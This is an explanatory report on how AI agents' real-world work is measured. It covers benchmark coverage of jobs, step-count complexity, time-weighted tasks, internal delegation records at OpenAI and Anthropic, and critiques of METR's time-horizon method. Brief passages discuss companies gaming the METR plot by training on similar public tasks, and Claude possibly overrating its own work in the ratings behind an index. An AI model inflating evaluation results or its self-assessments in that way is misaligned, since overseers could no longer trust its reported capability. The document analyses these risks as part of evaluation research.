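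Wang and colleagues defined coverage as the share of job families or work activities that at least one benchmark task involves. Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 job families on the domain map (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities on the activity map (85.4%). This measure is generous because a single task is enough to cover a whole family. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, had the widest coverage of any single benchmark, though it has only 220 tasks.

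The number of tasks in each family reveals a much larger imbalance. According to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, the chart in the paper has 8,622 entries under computer and mathematical work. That is about 45% of the 19,179 that Wang and colleagues placed on the domain map. They put the family's share of US employment at 7.6%. The true share may be lower still, because the same chart gives it 5.2 million workers, which is nearer 3% of American jobs than 8%. Other families do most of their work on computers and hardly appear in the benchmarks:

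| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark entries |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience. Programming tasks are easy to state and check automatically, while a manager's goals are often ambiguous and the results may take months to appear.

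Benchmark tasks also cluster around two activities, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers". Wang and colleagues estimate that these account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, weighted by their importance in each occupation. Both shares are close to the 2.4% average across all 41 activities, yet benchmarks test these two far more than the rest. A more serious gap is that benchmarks include almost no tasks from the category "Interacting with Others", and none for some of its activities, such as guiding and motivating subordinates.

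A task can be relevant to an occupation without being realistic. About 27% of the benchmark tasks involved only one activity, and just 8.5% drew on more than three job families. Tasks written by people, such as those in GDPval, tended to be broader than automatically generated ones.

### Complexity in place of time

Wang and colleagues also wanted a scale for comparing agents across all this work, so they count workflow steps. They rejected human time because, in their view, it mixes the difficulty of a task with differences in ability between the people who do it. They rejected a simple count of the agent's actions because that depends on the agent's tools and habits.

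The method starts with the record of an agent's run, which may contain hundreds of clicks and commands. An automated procedure groups these into small steps, each with its own goal, and then groups the small steps into larger ones. For example, one series of clicks becomes "Adjust title fonts and sizes" and another becomes "Switch between colour themes". Together they form "Edit layout and theme". The complexity of a piece of work is the number of small steps it contains, so editing the layout and theme has a complexity of 2. The procedure also checks whether the agent succeeded at each piece.

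Autonomy then has a precise definition:

autonomy = the largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H

SR(k) is the agent's success rate on pieces of work with complexity k, and H is the success rate the user requires, such as 80%. Like a time horizon, this is a limit on how large a piece of work the agent can finish without help, but measured in steps.

Wang and colleagues report autonomy in each domain as a curve of success against complexity rather than a single level. In every domain except computing, business and office work, the agents' records contained little or nothing above a complexity of 6, so the data cannot show where the limit lies. In software engineering, where agents did best, success fell sharply as complexity rose. It fell less sharply in design work. Across the four types of activity, agents did well at mental processes and work output. They were worse at finding information and dealing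 with other people, particularly on the simpler tasks. The project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, lists more agent records among the things needed to measure autonomy fully.

In one example, a user asks for a reinforcement-learning algorithm and requires 80% success. The task has a complexity of 14, where the success curve for that kind of work is below 80%. Wang and colleagues would therefore have the user split the job into simpler parts and give those to the agent, which is practical advice that a single benchmark score could not provide.

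Counting steps avoids some of the faults of measuring tasks by human time. Repeated actions collapse into one step, so a long, monotonous task doesn't count as a complex one, and nobody has to pay people to set baseline times. But the count depends on how the agent went about the work. A roundabout method can add steps, and an agent that gives up early records few steps even if the task is hard. Wang and colleagues criticise human time for depending on the person, but their own measure depends on the agent in much the same way. METR at least gets a task's length from people and the success rate from the agent, whereas Wang and colleagues get both from the same run.

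The examples that Wang and colleagues give for each level raise the same doubt:

| Complexity | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 | Open a particular menu in an online dictionary |
| 4 | Write functions that load and prepare three sets of data |
| 8 | Try to find instructions for fine-tuning a model in its README file |
| 14 | Implement a reinforcement-learning algorithm |

Most programmers would find it easier to look for instructions in a file than to write the data-loading functions, yet the search scores twice as high for complexity. The agent may have taken a long time to find the instructions. To check the scale, Wang and colleagues had a language model compare tasks from neighbouring levels. It rated the higher-level task more complex 82.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They defined the more complex task as the one a person would expect to take more steps, so the check compares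 one count of steps with another and provides little evidence about difficulty.

The scale also leaves out much of what makes work complex. Wang and colleagues follow Robert Wood's 1986 analysis, which divides complexity into the number of steps, how the steps depend on one another, and how much conditions change along the way. They measure only the number of steps, because the other two are hard to judge from a benchmark's task descriptions.

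The formula can also give an agent a higher autonomy score than its results on simpler tasks would support. Suppose an agent succeeds on 85% of two-step tasks, 70% of three-step tasks, 82% of four-step tasks and fewer than half of anything longer. With H at 80%, its autonomy is 4, even though it falls short at 3. This could happen in practice, since the agents had particular trouble with some simple tasks. A stricter rule would stop at the first level where the agent fails to reach H. None of this affects the map of benchmarks, which does not use the complexity scale.

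### Weighting tasks by working time

The weights in the formula for the share of a job are still missing. For most occupations, nobody has recorded working time as the analyst did for the information clerk, and O\*NET has only frequencies. A task's frequency can differ greatly from its share of working time. For example, a worker might answer seven customer calls a day and write one report. Calls are seven of the eight things the worker does, or 88%. If each call takes 15 minutes and the report fills the rest of a seven-hour day, calls take only 25% of the time.

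Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the missing durations for nearly 18,000 tasks in 876 occupations. They treat the time a worker spends on a task as a product:

time per day = times per day × time for one instance

The first factor, how often a task is done, comes from O\*NET. "Hourly or more" becomes seven times a day, "several times daily" becomes two, and the rarer categories become fractions. For the second factor, how long a task takes to do once, a language model was first asked to estimate each task's length, but its answers added up to more hours than people work. It was then asked the easier question of which of two tasks takes longer. Uncertain answers were discarded, and each occupation's tasks were ranked by the number of comparisons in which they were judged to take longer.

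Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then converted the ranking into durations in minutes. The durations had to follow the ranking and, multiplied by the task frequencies, add up to seven hours a day. Where many sets of durations met these conditions, they chose the one with the widest gap between the longest and shortest tasks. In 64% of occupations, no set met every condition, and they had to drop part of the ranking, starting from the shortest tasks.

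To test the estimated rankings, 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, including lawyers, software developers and secretaries, gave their own. The workers' combined rankings correlated with the estimated ones at between 0.50 and 0.66, about as well as a single worker's ranking matched the group's. The durations are less certain than the rankings. In the average occupation, the most different solution that still met the conditions was 1.5 hours away from the published one, which is a lot in a seven-hour day.

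Frequency was a poor substitute for time. The ranking of tasks by frequency was significantly related to the ranking by time in only 131 of the 876 occupations, and the average correlation in those was −0.32, so the tasks people do most often tend to take up less of their day. Importance was a better substitute, with a significant relationship in 504 occupations. The split into core and supplemental tasks explained just 1.3% of the variation in time.

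The choice of weights changes which jobs look most open to AI. Economists call a task "exposed" if AI could cut the time it takes by a set amount, such as half. A well-known method by Eloundou and colleagues adds up an occupation's exposed tasks and gives supplemental tasks half the weight of core ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared it with their time shares:

| Occupation | Exposed share of tasks | Exposed share of working time |
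|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
| Economists | 44% | 88% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Massage therapists have several exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but spend most of the day on massage. Actuaries have many tasks that involve negotiating and explaining, but spend most of their time on calculation and analysis. Weighting tasks by time instead of using the older weights removes 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations from the list, and nine of those 11 are clerical or customer service jobs.

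None of these percentages measures autonomy. An actuary whose calculations take half as long with AI still has to set them up and check them. The task frequencies come from jobholders' ratings, which are among the less consistent kinds of job data. The method also assumes that how often people do a task is unrelated to how fast they do it, although quick workers may well take on more.

The estimated durations could in principle connect a job to an agent's time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon might handle the seven 15-minute calls but struggle with the report, and the time shares would show how much of the day is left to the worker. But this calculation needs accurate durations in minutes, and the workers in the validation study only ranked tasks.

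## The case for measuring the work people actually hand to agents

Some AI companies have begun to judge agents by using records of what their own staff or customers asked agents to do to work out how often the agents succeeded. Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters should now rely on such records. Naam says benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score them, so they leave out the messiness of ordinary work.

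Every request in these records is work that somebody wanted done. Common requests count for more than rare ones, without anyone having to ask workers to rate them. However, the records cover only the work people chose to hand over, which may be a small and atypical part of their jobs.

### OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI's research staff use coding agents throughout the day. The company first analysed their sessions in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, and released a second report with the same title on 18 November.

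For the September report, an AI classifier, itself an agent, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed, since nobody timed people doing the same work. The company also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the success rate a good deal. If 100 tasks produce 30 clear successes, 30 clear failures and 40 that the classifier cannot settle, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere between 30% and 70%.

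A task could count as a success in September even if a person had helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. In November OpenAI used an updated method and estimated how often agents finished with no intervention at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

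| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October rates look low by comparison, but the table counts only work that agents finished alone, while OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction.

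Unassisted success is also a poor measure of an agent's usefulness. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people for the November study. In a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". People apparently value an agent that often needs help, provided helping it takes less time than doing the work themselves.

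Results varied widely by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models and serving them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second result as a 75% failure rate. That is too harsh, because it counts a task as a failure even if the agent finished it after one correction from a researcher.

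The 79% also needs careful interpretation, because watching a training run all afternoon may be one short check repeated, like the store clerk answering customers' questions. If OpenAI's estimates treat it as a four-hour task, some of the success in the longer bands comes more from repeating short tasks than from the ability to do long, connected work.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

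Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. The first measurement is the closest to job analysis. Anthropic lists the tasks that make up its AI research and development, weights them by human working time, and grades how involved Claude is in each.

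One of the grades is that AI "leads", which The Rundown AI explains as Claude completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In Anthropic's example, Claude finds the fault in a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and asks an engineer whether to deploy it. By this standard, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, contrasts leading with a stage at which AI "collaborates", and describes the worry that AI will come to make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

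Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% have different denominators. OpenAI divides successes by the tasks that researchers delegated, while Anthropic divides by all the work, including what nobody gave to Claude. Anthropic's figure can therefore rise because Claude has improved or because more engineers have decided to let it take the lead. It comes closer to showing how much of a job agents are doing, which descriptions of occupations were meant to help measure. But it does not show how often the agent would succeed if left alone, because the definition includes supervision.

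Automation also changes how many hours people spend on each task, which is a problem when weighting by working time but not when using a fixed job description. If a team spends 20 of its 40 weekly hours repairing pipelines and Claude takes over the repairs, the team might then need only two hours a week to supervise them. Claude would lead half of the team's work measured by the old hours, but only 2 hours out of 22, or 9%, measured by the hours people still spend. Two companies in the same situation could publish very different figures depending on which hours they used.

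Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the index. If it consistently overrated its own work, the 26% would be too high, but that could hardly explain a rise from under 1%. Changing the rater would be a harder problem, because a company could not tell whether a rise came from the work or from the new model's ratings unless the new model also re-rated the old records. Job analysts face the same difficulty when a new panel of workers takes over a survey, but their panels do not usually rate their own performance.

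### What Claude's users ask for

AI researchers are unusual workers, and they know the tools very well. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) covers a far larger population, made up of people who use the Claude chat service and businesses that connect their own software to the model. Anthropic matched November 2025 transcripts to tasks in O\*NET. It then had Claude answer set questions about the anonymised transcripts, including how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user gave Claude and whether Claude succeeded.

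Claude generally succeeded, but its success rate fell as the time a person would need increased. Anthropic compares this to the pattern in benchmarks of long tasks. The similarity modestly supports using human time as a measure, since it appeared in requests that no test designer had selected. The support isn't independent, though, because the same model judged the outcomes and may rate work that looks big more harshly.

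Success in a conversation also differs from success in a test run because the user can help. A user who dislikes the first answer can explain the problem again, supply a missing file or give Claude a smaller piece of the task. Anthropic classed 52% of conversations on the chat service as "augmentation", in which the user learns from Claude or works through the task with it, and 45% as "automation". The success rate for long tasks therefore partly reflects users' help, and an evaluator interested in autonomy would want the rate for automated conversations alone.

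Matching conversations to O\*NET shows that people delegate a narrow range of work. Anthropic found just over 3,000 work tasks in the chat service, roughly a sixth of those in the database. The ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of conversations, including 6% for modifying software to correct errors. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of conversations and 46% of the business traffic.

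That last figure is almost the same as the 45% of benchmark entries that Wang and colleagues placed under computer and mathematical work. The benchmarks therefore roughly match what businesses sent to Claude in late 2025, although they concentrate far too heavily on programming to match employment. Which comparison matters depends on whether a benchmark is meant to represent the economy or the current market for agents. A benchmark that copied the market would not show whether an agent could do work that nobody had yet tried to give it.

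Anthropic also used the success rates to revise its estimates of how exposed each occupation is to AI. It weighted observed tasks by their importance in the job and by Claude's success at them. This is the same calculation the previous section used for the share of a job, with importance as the weights and user transcripts in place of a benchmark. By this measure, Claude could do a large part of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, among others. The transcripts fill in many of the missing success rates, but only for tasks that people bring to Claude.

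### How the choice of tasks changes the success rate

People tend to delegate tasks they expect agents to handle successfully, and their expectations change. OpenAI warned in November that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents between March and October. Its figures therefore do not isolate changes in the agents' ability.

The effect can be large. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks a month to an agent that succeeds on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, the rates OpenAI found for two of its kinds of work. The task mixes below are invented.

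| Month | Monitoring tasks | Coding tasks | Agent's success on each kind | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 90 | 79% and 25% | 30% |
| Second | 40 | 60 | 79% and 25% | 47% |
| Third | 10 | 90 | 85% and 35% | 40% |

The agent stays the same between the first and second months, but its success rate rises by more than half because researchers have learnt what it is good at. In the third month, the agent is better at both kinds of work, but its success rate falls because researchers go back to giving it mostly code.

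A company can remove this part of the problem by calculating every month's result for the same mix of tasks. If the mix were half of each kind, the result would be 52% in both of the first two months and 60% in the third. This method requires a success rate for each kind of work at each date, and it doesn't correct for researchers' choices within a kind. They may learn to hand over only code that resembles something the agent has written before, and that change wouldn't be visible in a category called "coding". Tasks that nobody delegates have no success rate to adjust. To get one, a company would have to give agents a random sample of its work, including tasks that the staff were fairly sure would fail, and few managers would want to pay for that.

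The evidence on how the mix of work has changed is conflicting. For its September report, OpenAI sorted its agents' output with a scheme that the research group Epoch AI developed, inspired by O\*NET. The scheme divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown noticeably, while high-level planning remained a very small fraction. If monitoring was already one of the easier kinds of work, its growth would have raised the average success rate.

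Meanwhile, people have been giving agents more ambitious work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI also reports that its researchers now delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting results into bands of human time keeps longer tasks from lowering the average, but if the tasks within each band have also become harder, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. OpenAI's figures do not show which effect was larger.

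How much people delegate can also change without any clear link to the model's ability. In the Economic Index, the share of chat conversations in which users gave Claude a task and let it finish with little discussion rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% by November, although Claude had not become less capable. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and lasting memory, may have encouraged people to work with the model more closely.

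### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam uses the companies' records to challenge the time horizons that come from benchmarks. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data for matching models, and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a technical summary published with the model. Naam also makes the comparison using the most capable models available on 1 September, which had an estimated benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

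Twelve minutes sounds implausibly short for agents that finish nearly half of all tasks lasting two to four hours. Yet OpenAI's published rates lead to a similar number. If each rate in the table applies to the middle of its band, METR's formula gives the following horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

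Naam's estimate for OpenAI is therefore a reasonable reading of the data. The same calculation weakens a second claim, that progress on real work is much slower than the forecasts imply. The horizon at 80% success barely moved, as Naam says, but the horizon at 50% grew 2.6-fold in seven months. It doubled about every five months, close to the 131-day doubling time that METR found for models released since 2023.

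The 80% figure is also fragile, because it lies far outside the two bands used to calculate it. If agents had succeeded on 31% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would double to 32 minutes, even though they had done slightly worse. More data on tasks of under an hour, where success reaches 80%, would solve this.

The benchmark horizons in Naam's comparison were converted to METR's scale from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR did not measure them. Naam lists the choice of index among the objections readers have raised. The conversion relies on the two measures continuing to move together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best index score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% that October. A formula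 fitted to one period could therefore easily be wrong for the next.

The 26.7-hour figure is especially uncertain. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. At that ratio, these models would have 50% horizons of roughly 107 to 160 hours, and METR calls its readings unreliable above 16 hours. The comparison between matching models is safer because it compares a company's work with that company's own model and because the horizons are shorter. If the internal figures are the same in both of Naam's comparisons, the matched benchmark horizons are between six and seven hours.

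**Impossible tasks.** METR checks that at least one person can complete each of its tasks. Nobody does this for a researcher's requests, some of which nobody could complete because the data are missing or the idea is wrong. Even a small share of impossible requests greatly shortens the 80% horizon. The agent from the earlier example has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. If 15% of requests of every length are impossible, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon drops below eight minutes. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length, so it has no 80% horizon.

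Impossible requests alone could thus account for a factor of four in Naam's 33. These requests are part of the work, but a human researcher would fail at them too. To measure an agent's ability by the tasks people delegate to it, a company would need to know how often its own staff succeed at the same requests.

The two sides of the comparison may also measure hours differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the project. If the estimates for delegated work assume an employee who knows the code, a task that counts as one hour at OpenAI might take one of METR's baseliners three hours. The ratio of 33 would then fall to 11 when measured in baseliners' hours.

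Naam also lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of other companies, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents can do on real work. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data and complains that the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's 26% figure cannot be converted into a time horizon because it measures who led the work, not success rates for tasks of different lengths.

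Outside evaluators have seen more evidence but cannot publish all of it. METR examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and was free to share its main conclusions about risk. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so releasing it might not have settled the argument with Naam.

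## Does human time measure how hard a task is?

Naam objects to benchmark horizons partly because an hour of a hired programmer's time and an hour of an OpenAI researcher's may represent quite different amounts of difficulty. Wang and colleagues distrusted human time enough to count workflow steps instead, but METR describes its horizon as "a measure of the difficulty of a task". Whether human time measures difficulty depends on why the task took as long as it did.

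### Why a task takes an hour

Four tasks can each take a programmer an hour for different reasons. The first has a dozen small steps, each depending on the step before. The second has only three steps, but they are hard. In the third, the programmer starts a program within ten minutes and waits fifty minutes for it to finish. The fourth is a 20-minute repair that takes an hour because the programmer has never used the language.

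Extra steps and hard steps should both count toward difficulty, though not necessarily equally, since either can make an agent fail. Suppose an agent gets each small step right 97% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It finishes the twelve-step task in 69% of attempts (0.97¹²). If it gets each hard step right 80% of the time, it finishes the three-step task in 51% of attempts (0.8³). Both tasks take a person an hour, so human time cannot predict the difference.

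Time spent waiting should not count toward a task's difficulty, because waiting takes no skill and an agent can do it as well as a person can. But an employer still has to pay a programmer who is waiting, so a human time that suits a comparison of costs may be a poor measure of difficulty.

Slowness is harder to classify. It comes from the person rather than the task, and a faster programmer would take less time. But some of it comes from being new to the project, and the agent is new to it too. METR gives the person and the agent the same instructions, which makes the comparison fair but means that its hours measure how long a task takes a newcomer.

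METR's human times are single totals, so they do not show how much time people spent on steps, waiting or confusion. But METR has screen recordings of many attempts, in which an analyst could mark the waiting and the false starts.

### Time study in the factory

Industrial engineers have their own way of handling fast and slow workers. In a time study, the engineer chooses a qualified worker, settles on one method for the job, divides it into short elements and times each element over many repetitions. The engineer also gives the worker's pace a *performance rating*. A rating of 100% means a pace that a trained worker could keep up all day without undue strain. Two sums then turn the stopwatch reading into a standard:

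normal time = observed time × rating

standard time = normal time × (1 + allowance)

Say a worker assembles a pump in 40 minutes and the engineer rates the pace at 120%. The normal time is 40 × 1.2 = 48 minutes. The rating is meant to correct for differences in pace, so a slower colleague who takes 60 minutes at a rating of 80% has the same normal time. The engineer then adds an *allowance* for rest, personal needs and unavoidable delays, such as a late delivery of parts. With an allowance of 15%, the standard time is 48 × 1.15, or about 55 minutes.

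The rating is also the weakest part of the method because it is one observer's opinion. An engineer who rated the first worker at 110% would set the standard at about 51 minutes.

METR does not rate its baseliners' pace. It pays many of them bonuses for speed, so they may well work faster than they could sustain for a whole week. METR also reports that the people who attempt its software tasks have more experience than those who attempt its machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. An hour-long machine learning task may therefore be easier than an hour-long software task, and the human times are not adjusted for this.

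METR does not add an allowance either. With a 15% allowance, an eight-hour shift contains just under seven hours of work at normal pace, so an ordinary employee would need part of a second day to finish a task that takes a baseliner eight hours.

METR also has far fewer attempts to time than a factory engineer does, typically about four per task. The engineer can time the same worker on the same operation dozens of times, but a programmer who has found a fault once will find it much faster the second time, so METR needs a new person for every attempt.

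Still, performance rating would hardly work for programming. An engineer can see that someone is tightening bolts quickly, but can't tell whether a programmer who stares at the screen for ten minutes is stuck or solving the problem. METR doesn't have to judge pace because it scores the result of the whole task. A time counts only if the work passes the same check that the agent's work must pass. That time includes the thinking, wrong turns and repairs that a list of elements would leave out and that agents also need to do. For long and varied work, this improves on the factory method.

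### Nguyen and Fithian's test of the scale

METR's logistic formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes the task harder by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

Their main model uses item response theory to estimate the AIs' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together:

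log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

θ = f(log2 t) + family effect + task effect

Here p is the chance that an AI succeeds, α is its ability, θ is the task's difficulty and t is the task's human time. The number β is the same for every AI. The function f converts human time into difficulty. In METR's formula, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced it with a spline, a smooth curve that can flatten or steepen but never fall, and fitted its shape to the results. The task effect allows a single task to be harder or easier than is typical for its human time, and the family effect allows the same for a whole family of near-variants.

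METR (2026) had recommended a spline in its January note on the measure's limits but not adopted one, partly to keep the method easy to understand. When METR later tried a separate spline for each AI, the predictions did not improve. Nguyen and Fithian use one curve for all the AIs, so they have much more data to fit it.

The model also accounts for the similarity of repeated runs on the same task. If runs were independent, METR's approach would predict that an AI either passes every run or fails every run on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%. Running an agent six more times on one task therefore gives much less information about its ability than running it once on each of six new tasks.

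The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, as METR assumed, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, a half-hour task is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

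Six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, including GPT-4o, are the most affected. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. An AI with a four-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success at every task length, so the nearly fourfold difference in their horizons greatly overstates the difference in their capability.

A flat stretch also makes a horizon unstable, since a small change in success moves the 50% point a long way. This may partly explain why the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell so far when METR revised its tasks, one of them from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour changed by only 7%. The flat stretch can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5's horizon is far above it and also moved a long way.

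To check that their curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group with a model fitted to the other four. They compared these predictions with those of METR's formula, using a version with one slope for all AIs, which predicts better than METR's usual version. Their model did better on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AIs with short horizons, and for most individual AIs the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the flat stretch matters much more for tracing AI progress in 2023 and 2024 than for comparing current models.

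Two terms from the paper help in judging other benchmarks. Human time has *predictiveness* if longer tasks are reliably harder for AIs. It has *comparability* if equal increases in length mean equal increases in difficulty. METR's software tasks have good predictiveness overall, but it is weaker between 2 and 30 minutes, which damages comparability. Human time can be less predictive for other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time had little relation to success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found low predictiveness across a broad range of economically relevant work.

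The curve ends at 30 hours, the length of the longest task, and there is no reason to expect the straight line to continue beyond that. A month-long task could be only slightly harder for an agent than a week-long one, or much harder, and we could not tell which from METR's formula.

Nguyen and Fithian assumed, without testing, that METR's tasks are like real work, that one number is enough to describe difficulty, and that METR measured the human times well.

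### Errors in the human times

Many of the human times are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. These tasks are concentrated among the long ones, where the strongest agents' horizons now lie. METR (2026) had timed people on 6 of the 14 longest tasks in its original set, and on 5 of 31 after the January revision. The revision also changed the human times of 26 existing tasks.

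Measuring the rest would be expensive. At $143.61 an hour, METR's price for a human expert, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs over $5,700. Four attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost nearly $700,000, and many of the attempts would fail. The still longer tasks in METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, would cost even more per attempt.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR's Alexander Barry (2026) compared successful attempts at the same task to work out how noisy the times are. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, which Barry approximated by the average of the attempts. So if one person finishes a task in an hour, its true length could easily be 20 minutes or three hours. By the same calculation, the geometric mean of four attempts is within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the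 time. Experts' estimates were the least accurate, with 80% of them within a factor of four.

Random errors like these make success appear to fall less steeply with task length than it really does, because some short tasks are labelled as long and some long ones as short. The flatter curve lowers 80% horizons and raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The longest recorded times are also likely to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated.

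Barry tried two corrections. One was to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. The other was to add noise, see how the horizons changed, and extrapolate back to noise-free data. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The second method is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by as much as 150%.

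Leaving out failed attempts, by contrast, makes the time estimate too low. Suppose three people try a task, one finishes in two hours and the others give up after six. METR records two hours, although the two failures suggest that most people would need longer. It is hard to know how much to correct for this, because some of those who gave up may have quit for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, such as a better-paid job elsewhere. Barry lists this correction among the changes that would be reasonable but needed too much work for the note.

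ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 includes failed attempts. It also accounts for the uncertainty in average times based on very few people and in guesses for tasks that nobody completed. The confidence intervals for the time horizons widened by only 14%, presumably because the choice of tasks had already made them wide. The doubling times barely changed.

The horizons themselves were much more sensitive to a systematic error in the human times. Barry's estimate of the spread between baseliners implies that such an error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.2, close to ErnestScribbler's 2.3. This could happen if METR's baseliners were unusually fast or slow as a group, a difference that performance ratings are meant to correct.

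If stronger baseliners attempted the harder tasks, the human times would be too short for the long tasks and about right for the short ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data to do so. Suppose horizons seem to grow from one hour to eight hours in 21 months, which is three doublings at seven months each. If the people who did the one-hour tasks would have needed 16 hours for the eight-hour ones, horizons actually doubled four times, at just over five months each. Overestimating human times for the longest tasks would instead make growth look too fast.

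### The critics and METR's replies

Even perfectly accurate human times would not make a horizon estimate reliable if it relied on too few tasks. shash42 (2025) points out in *How to game the METR plot* that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. If a model can do exactly half of all such tasks, it could easily score anywhere from 24% to 76% depending on which 14 were chosen. METR's curve also uses shorter and longer tasks, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

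shash42 adds that the topics of those 14 tasks are public, so an AI company could raise its horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. To see whether the few tasks that are public in full distort the results, Barry removed them, about 15% of the total. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

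Nearly all of that drop came from the research-engineering problems in RE-Bench. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 is generally good at making programs run better. A handful of tasks can therefore add nearly five hours to a horizon even without cheating. But the test does not refute shash42's point about topics, because a company that trained on similar problems would also improve on the private tasks.

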